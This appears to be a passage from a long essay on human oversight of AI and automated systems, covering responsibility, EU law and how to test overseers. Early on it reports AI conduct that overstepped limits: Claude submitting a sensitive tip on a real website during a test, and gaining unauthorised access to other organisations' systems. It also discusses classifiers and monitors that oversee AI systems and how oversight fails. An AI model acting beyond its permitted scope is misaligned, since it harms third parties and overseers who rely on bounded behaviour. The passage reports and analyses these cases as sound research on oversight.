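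The tip did little damage. The police had not known about it, and when they looked, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted on a real website, and describes the impact of all the cases it found as minimal.

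No human overseer can take credit for that. The spam marking kept the tip from investigators more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to stop. If the tip had got through, detectives might have acted on it within days, so *t*₁ alone would have been many times longer than *T*. Shutting down the test in September prevented further submissions but had no effect on this one.

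This was a company's internal test and not a high-risk system in use, so it is not evidence of whether anyone complied with Article 14. It shows how long detection can take when people rely on reviewing records afterwards, and it was not the only such case that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January, which the company identified at least six months after it happened. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them because there were too many for any team of people to read.

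### Buying time

A designer can give the overseer of a fast system enough time to intervene by making *T* longer, even if she acts no faster. If the agent that emailed a claimant's file had held each message for ten minutes before sending it, the overseer who needed seven minutes would have been in time. The benefits agency could suspend a payment for two weeks before ending the claim, or keep paying until the time for objections has passed.

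Another method is to give an agent permissions in stages. At first it might only draft letters, then send them to colleagues, and write to claimants only once its record justifies it. Designers can also replace irreversible actions with reversible ones, for instance by archiving files instead of deleting them. Nannini and colleagues recommend confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where technically feasible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust.

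A second system can hold back suspicious actions so that people don't have to examine every action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for certain kinds of dangerous behaviour during tests. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then take as long as she needs to respond. However, she depends on the classifier to detect the problem, so the classifier now makes the first and most urgent decision.

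All these measures slow the agent down. If a task has 12 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, holding every step for ten minutes adds two hours. If only three steps are irreversible, holding just those adds half an hour. For tasks that branch, Nannini and colleagues suggest reducing the delay further by having the agent keep working on anything that does not depend on the held action, and reassess the steps that do depend on it before carrying them out. They worry that otherwise oversight becomes a bottleneck and organisations respond by overseeing less.

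Holding only certain types of action for review saves less time when dangerous actions look like harmless ones. A rule that holds submissions by type treats a form that reports a murder the same as one that orders a catalogue. Holding every form would have caught the Philadelphia tip, but if an agent submitted 1,000 forms a day, a person would need more than eight hours to check them at 30 seconds each. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision.

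Delay can also harm the people whom oversight is meant to protect. A two-week pause before a benefit stops gives the claimant time to object, but the same pause before a benefit starts leaves him without money for two weeks. The agency could reasonably delay only the first kind of decision. When a car is approaching an obstacle, the decision cannot be paused, and the only ways to gain time are to drive more slowly or warn the driver earlier.

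Delaying an automated action helps only if someone checks it during the delay. A ten-minute hold on the Philadelphia form would have made no difference if the form had then gone out automatically, because nobody examined the submission for 72 days.

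## Who is responsible when oversight fails

Suppose the caseworker confirms a faulty decision and the claimant loses his flat. The agency can truthfully say that a trained official, whose name is in the log, reviewed the case and had the power to reverse the decision. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have noticed and changed, and on whether the process by which she decides is her own.

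### Taking responsibility for a decision process

To own a process in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, a person needs well-founded beliefs that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the coin is random and has chosen to rely on it, so she has to answer for the result. A caseworker who decides, after months of checking, to trust the system on pension cases is in much the same position. Relying on the system is much less of a choice for a new colleague whose manager told her last week that it is nearly always right and whose screen preselects "confirm".

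An overseer assigned by an agency has good evidence that others will judge her, but not necessarily that her decisions affect anything. She may think that the system decides and her click is a formality, and in some offices she would be right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that military commanders who lack training and experience with an autonomous weapon may not see its actions as their own, however strictly the law holds them responsible for it.

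Formal roles still matter on this view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person's position in a recognised system of duties helps determine whether others can fairly hold her responsible. The caseworker's assignment therefore contributes to ownership, but she can hold the role without taking responsibility for how she decides.

People who never see their decisions as their own can still be open to blame. A caseworker could tell herself for years that the computer decides. But if she has seen her reversals restore people's payments, she has ignored good evidence that her decisions matter, and we can blame her for that.

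### What overseers feel responsible for

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gives some evidence about when overseers believe their decisions matter. In each round, participants watched a 40-second video of a flight. A sound announced an emergency, and the video stopped ten seconds later. A decision aid left participants between one and six actions, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

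In the first nine rounds, the decision aid always left the correct action among the options. Participants with only one option were therefore right unless they rejected it or ran out of time, and they decided better and faster than the others. Those with two options did no better than those with six, perhaps because the aid removed the least suitable actions first, so the remaining wrong option was plausible. The aid thus improved decisions only when it left one option, and a program that carried out that option automatically would have done at least as well without the participants.

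After the unavoidable crash in the last round, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one option felt less responsible, saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash, and felt they knew less about why it had happened. They did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did.

The experiment measured only how responsible participants felt. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so on Fischer's account no participant was responsible for it, even those who felt they were. The results are still relevant to ownership, which requires a person to see that her decisions have effects. Participants with one option largely lacked that belief, with good reason.

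Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer people pseudo-choices to preserve their sense of responsibility. For example, an agency could add a "refer for review" button that sends files to an inbox nobody reads. Its caseworkers might then feel more responsible without being able to prevent any more errors. The study's participants were mostly inexperienced and no real drone was at risk, so it is uncertain how strongly real overseers would react.

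### The moral crumple zone

Other people may also blame an overseer for more than she controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails protects the system's reputation. Elish also mentions that operators tend to become "liability sponges".

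One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

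The French investigators listed faults in the system's feedback and in the pilots' training as well as the pilots' errors. According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish concludes that responsibility for flight has not been distributed in the way that control over it has.

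Operators are not always blamed when oversight fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give massive overdoses to at least six patients. Its display indicated that the dose had not been delivered, so some technicians repeated it. The first overdose did not become public for almost two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly just after highly publicised accidents, when the operator is visible and the causes are still unclear.

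Elish chose these cases to explain the concept, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. But the conditions for such blame exist in public offices. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's view that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the understanding or time to influence them. She describes this as setting the human up for failure.

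### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the car's systems and to take over in an emergency. A video from inside the car showed her looking down shortly before the impact. She said she had been checking the screen used to monitor the car, but police found that her phone had been streaming a television show.

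The car's sensors had detected Herzberg several seconds before impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking and Volvo's built-in safety features while its own software was driving. According to Elish, Volvo's system would have been expected to stop the car in time. Within days of the crash, before investigators had published these findings, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

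The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

But the investigators also criticised Uber heavily. The company had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It had cameras in its cars but rarely checked the recordings, and several months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The investigators attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. They also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

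In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because if the investigators were right, the outcome depended on whether she paid attention, and she could have put her phone away. But Elish's concept fits the way the criminal law distributed the blame. Only Vasquez was prosecuted for the death, even though Uber had given her a monotonous task, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and switched off the braking that could have made up for her inattention.

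### When a duty to intervene is fair

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that blaming someone for failing to intervene is fair only if she had a real chance to prevent the harm. They accept that the law may require people in automated cars to watch the road, as long as this leads to fewer accidents than letting the cars drive unsupervised. Even then, the duty should cover only dangers that a person could reasonably have foreseen and reacted to in time.

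They doubt that people could fulfil such a duty in a very safe car. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Suppose an automated car had one every 2 million kilometres. Someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year in it would need to prevent an accident about once in 130 years, and stay alert all that time. They might also cause accidents by intervening when nothing was wrong.

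Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that publicly blaming a person for a death she had no real chance of preventing is a form of defamation. It is worse when the state does so, because its condemnation carries authority. By this standard, an agency could fairly blame a caseworker for missing an obvious error if she had time to read the file, but not if she had to clear 400 files a day.

They suggest instead that all users of automated cars could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. All users impose a similar risk on others, so the one whose car happens to crash has done nothing worse than the rest. Victims would receive compensation without anyone pretending that a passenger could have saved them. A welfare agency could similarly compensate claimants from its own budget whether or not a caseworker was at fault. This would be fairer than making caseworkers pay, since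 the agency chose the system and benefits from it.

### Tracing blame to earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible if he chose to drink knowing that he would drive and might hurt someone. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier choice.

Tracing can base the inattentive caseworker's responsibility on an earlier decision, even though her habitual clicks may not respond to reasons. Suppose she decided in January to stop reading files because nobody else in the office read them, and in June she confirms a decision that counted a pension twice. She may not have guidance control over her click in June, but she had it over her decision in January, when she could have foreseen that she would miss errors. If reading the file would not have revealed the error, her decision to stop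 reading made no difference, and the blame for the error lies elsewhere or with nobody.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss how responsibility can also trace to other people. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency but can override. A pilot should check in advance that the cockpit will let him do his duty, or have someone else check. If he does neither and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because of that neglect. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they did their work badly, the responsibility may trace to them.

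Overseers have a similar duty to find out whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. Designers should make it possible to find this out without undue difficulty. For example, a caseworker could reasonably ask whether her reversals reach the payment system. But if the software company has hidden the answer from its customers, we can't blame her for failing to find out.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from enablers such as designers, manufacturers and safety officers. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers never introduced a crucial safeguard. The operators have an excuse because the safeguard was not their job, and the safety officers are to blame. In the caseworker's agency, the blame could lie with the manager who set the number of files, or with the designers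 who showed her only a total although they knew she needed to see each payment.

Blaming an enabler does not automatically excuse the operator. Uber's choices made inattention more likely in Tempe, but they did not force Vasquez to look at her phone. Enablers also cannot escape blame by shifting it to someone else. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that people who try to avoid blame by deliberately arranging for a machine to do wrong are indirectly to blame for what it does. The same reasoning applies to an agency that appoints an overseer mainly to have someone to blame.

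### Whether responsibility can disappear

Some philosophers think that tracing can fail and leave a responsibility gap, in which blame is fitting but nobody can bear it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) see the same risk with cars when manufacturers know the limits of the software or the drivers and use terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the drivers.

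Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so there must be someone to blame. If there is nobody to blame, blame is not fitting and what happened was an accident.

This argument works against their definition of a gap, but a critic could instead define a gap as harm that nobody answers for, although people reasonably expect someone to. But in the weapon example, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks seem to have the better view. Programmers who keep quiet when they know that commanders overestimate a weapon are at fault, even if they do not feel responsible. The same is true of manufacturers who rely on terms and conditions that they know drivers cannot meet.

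It may still be impossible to find out who is to blame. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether we can know who. Dozens of engineers may have worked on the benefits system, and the vendor and the agency may each hold only part of the records. In that case, the caseworker is the easiest person to identify because the log records her click.

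### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions, not only to the overseer. They call the result "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They give it two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was very accurate, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system that stopped payments to people who moved home often could be right about most claimants. But it would track changes of address instead of entitlement,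 and would wrongly stop payments to people who moved often and were still entitled.

The reasons can belong to the overseer, designers, legislators or other people connected with the system. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it does and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The condition thus extends the ownership condition from one person's mind to an organisation.

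On this view, an override button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A caseworker with a button does not provide meaningful control if neither she nor anyone else understands what the system is doing. A program that raises every pension by the percentage parliament has set can meet both conditions even if nobody can stop individual payments, as long as it follows the statute and an official understands it and answers for it. Designers can also change a system's surroundings. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians.

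A system can be under meaningful control without being good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has only a motivating reason. Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns normative reasons. Drug addicts respond to motivating reasons, since they act on their desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to their good reasons to stop. Later work on meaningful control,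 however, often speaks of a system that follows people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

If a manager in a welfare office wants to stop as many payments as possible, a system that does so tracks the manager's motivating reasons but not the normative reason to pay people what the law entitles them to.

Veluwenkamp's second criticism is that tracking normative reasons may not identify who is responsible. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason is a reason for everyone. On such a theory, the fact that a family will go hungry is as much a reason for the designer as for the manager or the caseworker, so showing that a system tracks this reason does not single out any of them. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to judge how the system behaves, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

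The example of the commander's unlawful attack supports this solution. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, the weapon does not meet the tracking condition, yet the commander is clearly responsible. That responsibility must come from what the commander knew and chose, which falls under the tracing condition.

### Who pays and who faces a fine

Legal liability does not always follow moral responsibility. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks whether the developer of a piece of software, the company that bought it or the human resources professional who supervised its output should compensate someone harmed by the software. The EU has only partly answered this question.

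In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. But the proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human assessment when the system had only provided information or advice. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that it has no successor. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law.

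The new Product Liability Directive applies across the EU to products, including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. As Bauer explains, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by arguing that a third party, such as a careless overseer, contributed to the damage.

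But the directive would seldom help the caseworker's claimants. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, while a person whose benefit stops has usually lost only money. Wachter criticised the EU's liability rules in 2024 for neglecting financial losses and harms such as bias. A claimant might have a case under the directive if the loss of income caused a recognised psychological illness. Otherwise he would have to appeal against the decision or sue the agency under national law. If the agency broke data protection law, he could also seek compensation under the GDPR.

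Deployers face fines under Article 99 of the AI Act if they breach their duties under Article 26, including those on choosing overseers. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a welfare agency may risk less than a bank. For benefits systems, the duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Bauer argues, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback behind an AI product is real, for instance if the provider promises to pay when it fails.

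The fines concern how a deployer arranges oversight. An agency could be fined for assigning an untrained caseworker even if she makes no mistakes, and it may avoid a fine when a caseworker it has properly trained and equipped misses an error. The Act sets no fine for the caseworker herself, but it does not prevent the agency from disciplining her.

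## Designing and testing oversight that works

An agency that wants its caseworker to do more than click has to give her what she needs to find errors and correct them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective at reducing a system's risks if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give her this.
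- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other interests suitable weight.

On their account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, but an overseer is effective only if her intentions also fit the role. They imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system's high rankings of people of colour. He can be fully responsible for this, but his oversight is ineffective. Fischer's test does not require good intentions either, so passing it does not make someone a good overseer.

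In a footnote, Sterz and colleagues equate self-control with Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, but their definition seems more demanding because it requires being able to decide on any available action. In Frankfurt's example, Jones has guidance control even though he cannot decide against what Black wants. The ability Sterz and colleagues describe is closer to what Fischer calls regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. Their conditions also lack a counterpart to Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. An overseer could know exactly what her reversals do without accepting that others may judge her for how she decides.

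Sterz and colleagues think automation bias weakens epistemic access, so a caseworker who clicks through unread files may know too little to be effective or, by their definition, responsible. The narrow reading of Fischer's test has the same uncomfortable result.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The answer may depend on what the oversight is for. Faas and colleagues suggest that limited knowledge and influence matter less when people oversee a system mainly to improve its performance than when they oversee it to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

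The evidence on how to meet the conditions is uneven. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee systems in real settings.

### Judging the case first

The caseworker could decide each case before she sees the system's output. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who have seen an output can become anchored to it and notice mainly the information that fits it. Green cites experiments in which asking for a preliminary decision improved people's joint performance with an algorithm. But the pathologists who estimated the proportion of tumour cells before seeing the AI's estimate still changed some correct judgements to wrong ones.

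A preliminary decision also leaves useful evidence. If the caseworker recorded that she would continue a payment and changed her mind after seeing the system's output, the agency can ask her why. But she has to do all the work that the system was supposed to save. An agency could have her judge a random tenth of the files this way, but that would protect only the claimants in those files.

Asking for a preliminary decision is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. A compulsory delay is another. According to Sterz and colleagues, forced thinking time seems to partly counter anchoring, but it also makes people less willing to accept the system. Like other measures against over-reliance, cognitive forcing may make people more cautious without improving their judgment.

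More thought helps only if it leads to a check that could reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code that passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

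Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking of their own in 65 cases, but they looked at a relevant risk and produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant. One defective program ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

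A better forcing question for the caseworker might therefore be whether any income appears twice in the file. This question would help only with errors that someone has thought to ask about, but with just a 30-second delay, she would not know where to look.

The agency could not judge from her confidence whether she had checked well. In 79% of cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An interface that people like may not be a better one either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

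### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how well its officials detect a system's errors by planting some. In a non-binding guide to human oversight, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that systems include a "forced error" mode for this. In one of its examples, a system that allocates aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to recognise the mistake, mark it and give the correct range.

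Planted errors approximate Fischer's test, because each one gives the caseworker a reason to override. If she can't tell which files contain them, she presumably treats those files like the rest, so the result is evidence about her ordinary work. In an announced test, she may read with unusual care, in which case the result shows only what she can do when she is that careful.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to real errors. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results less informative. An agency could instead mix fictitious claimants into the ordinary queue and block any payment or notice in their names, though caseworkers would spend some of their time on these cases. Planting errors also makes them more common than they normally are. Since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the results may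 overstate how well caseworkers catch real ones.

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a caseworker catches 80% of errors or only 50%. If she catches each planted error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that she catches exactly *k* out of *n* is

*n*! / [*k*! (*n* − *k*)!] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Adding up these chances gives the risk of passing a poor detector or failing a good one.

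| Errors planted | Needed to pass | Chance that a 50% detector passes | Chance that an 80% detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

Twenty-eight is the smallest number of test errors that keeps both risks below 5%. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70%, with the same confidence, would take about 200. Waiting for real errors would be impractical with a good system. If it makes 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, a caseworker who checks 60 files a day would need more than 450 working days to see 28 errors, and someone else would have to know which files contained them.

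Measuring how often she rejects correct decisions takes more files. If she wrongly rejected 1% of them, she would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 correct decisions without a mistake, so making no mistakes on 300 is good evidence that her rate is below 1%. Overseer C would have needed a rate below one in 1,250 to improve the more accurate system, and showing this would take about 3,750 files without a mistake.

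These figures hold only if all the errors are equally hard to find, but in the programming experiment, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. An agency could let everyone pass by planting only easy errors, such as mistyped dates, so it would be better if an outside body chose the errors, perhaps from past appeals.

Planted errors may also improve detection. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of this. Any extra vigilance may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an annual exercise would not keep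 caseworkers alert.

### Time, reasons and a second reviewer

With 400 files in an eight-hour day, the caseworker has 72 seconds for each, compared with eight minutes if she has 60. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that longer checks find more errors. Limiting caseloads makes careful checking possible but cannot ensure it. It is also expensive, because an agency would need seven caseworkers to handle 400 files a day at 60 each.

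Choosing a different system may reduce the amount of human review needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. The second system may have been better at indicating which of its outputs were doubtful.

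Recording reasons takes less time, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may not override when they think they lack a good explanation. If the caseworker also had to give reasons for agreeing with the system, she could no longer avoid the writing by clicking "confirm". At a minute each, reasons for 60 decisions a day would take an hour. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, after she has decided and whichever way she decided, which would take six minutes a day.

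The evidence for this measure is indirect. In the emissions experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging an error meant extra work, but that doesn't show whether they would check better if accepting a suggestion took as much work as flagging an error. They might just write "file checked" every time. A reason that cites a particular entry is better evidence that someone has read the file.

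The value of a second reviewer depends on how the agency combines the two opinions. Suppose that the system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and that reviewers judge independently. Suppose also that every reviewer is as good as overseer C, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions.

| Rule for reversing a decision | Errors missed | Correct decisions reversed | Total wrong |
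|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Either of two reviewers can reverse | 20 | 189 | 209 |
| Two reviewers must agree | 180 | 1 | 181 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 52 | 3 | 55 |

Adding a second reviewer doubles the work but hardly changes the total number of errors if the agency follows either of the simple two-reviewer rules. Letting either reviewer reverse a decision could still be right if wrongly stopping a payment is much worse than wrongly continuing one. Adding a third reviewer, who would see only the 350 or so disputed files, reduces errors far more. Real gains would be smaller because, as Berger and colleagues found, people often make the same mistakes. The reviewers should not see each other's answers, or the second may follow the first.

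### Authority to stop

An overseer who expects trouble for intervening may keep quiet about what she has noticed. An agency could promise not to discipline anyone for stopping a decision in good faith, even if the decision turns out to be sound. The evidence for this is also indirect, and comes mainly from the judges who deferred more to an algorithm just before elections. The Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores, which suggests that some people may not need the protection.

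The main drawback is mistaken stops. AESIA recommends that systems have a way to be shut off immediately, along with a continuity plan for restoring the service. The plan should make a mistaken stop less damaging and perhaps make overseers less afraid of causing one. For individual files, the agency could let the caseworker pause any decision on her own but require a second opinion before she reverses it. That would let her act on a suspicion without her mistakes taking effect immediately.

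Rules cannot give overseers the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. It also recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy to help them stay attentive.

### Checklists and tests

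Langer and colleagues describe two ways auditors could assess compliance with Article 14. One is to use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer knows about her tendency to overtrust the system, that she has had adequate training and that there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a similar check that a human operator can take control at any time. The office where the caseworker has 72 seconds for each file could pass all of these checks.

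The alternative is to test oversight empirically. Researchers observe overseers for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Planting errors in the system's outputs would work well for this. But such tests need people with expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply in another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

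Langer and colleagues suggest using an empirical test only where a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but the caseworker's office might clearly pass the checklist and never be tested. It seems better to choose which offices to test by how much harm an undetected error could do.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone. Auditors can test error detection by planting errors, but to test synergy they would also have to compare the joint results with what the person and the system each achieve separately. The word "effectively"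 in Article 14 does not make clear which of these the law requires.

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to make the requirement more concrete. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development when AESIA revised its guide on 10 December 2025. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because organisations can always justify their approach in hindsight. Sterz and colleagues point out that even a finished standard will create only a presumption of compliance, so in a dispute the courts will still have to decide whether oversight was effective.

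AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one a person finally took. It also reads Article 14(4)(b) as placing final responsibility on the people who interact with the system, although point (b) mentions only awareness of automation bias. On that reading, an organisation could hold a caseworker responsible for the system's errors without evidence that she can detect them.

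### Control before the decision

Some proposals rely less on the individual overseer. Green wants to replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", which would require a public agency to justify an algorithm before using it. This approach would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency would have to show in a written report that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision does not require too much individual discretion for the algorithm to play its proposed role.

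If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then tests with the officials who would do the work, then monitoring once the algorithm is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 2018 began requiring city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology. The process would be slow, but if something went wrong, people would ask why the agency had adopted the algorithm as well as why the caseworker had missed the error.

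Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which applies similar caution to the overseers. Democracies limit the power of officials because officials can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and Laux would design oversight on the assumption that the same is true of overseers. In a welfare office, this might mean fixed terms for overseers, joint decisions in serious cases and outside review of their work.

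For AI agents, Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory* oversight, in which a person, the principal, exercises control mainly before the agent acts. She writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

In one example, the head of a research group uses an agent to manage her correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision is reasonable, but over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. She would miss this pattern if she checked the refusals one at a time, but she notices it when she inspects the whole week, and she changes the agenda. A similar inspection could reveal that a benefits system had become harsher towards one district.

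No agenda can cover everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must also supervise agents while they run, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance and thorough testing costs too much for most deployers. Baum and colleagues agree that the two kinds of oversight are complementary, and the conditions for handing a matter back are meant to connect them. But those conditions work only for trouble that the agent or a monitoring program can recognise. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspections could turn into "oversight theatre". They think organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot yet be made to follow an agenda reliably.

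### Who steers the single decision

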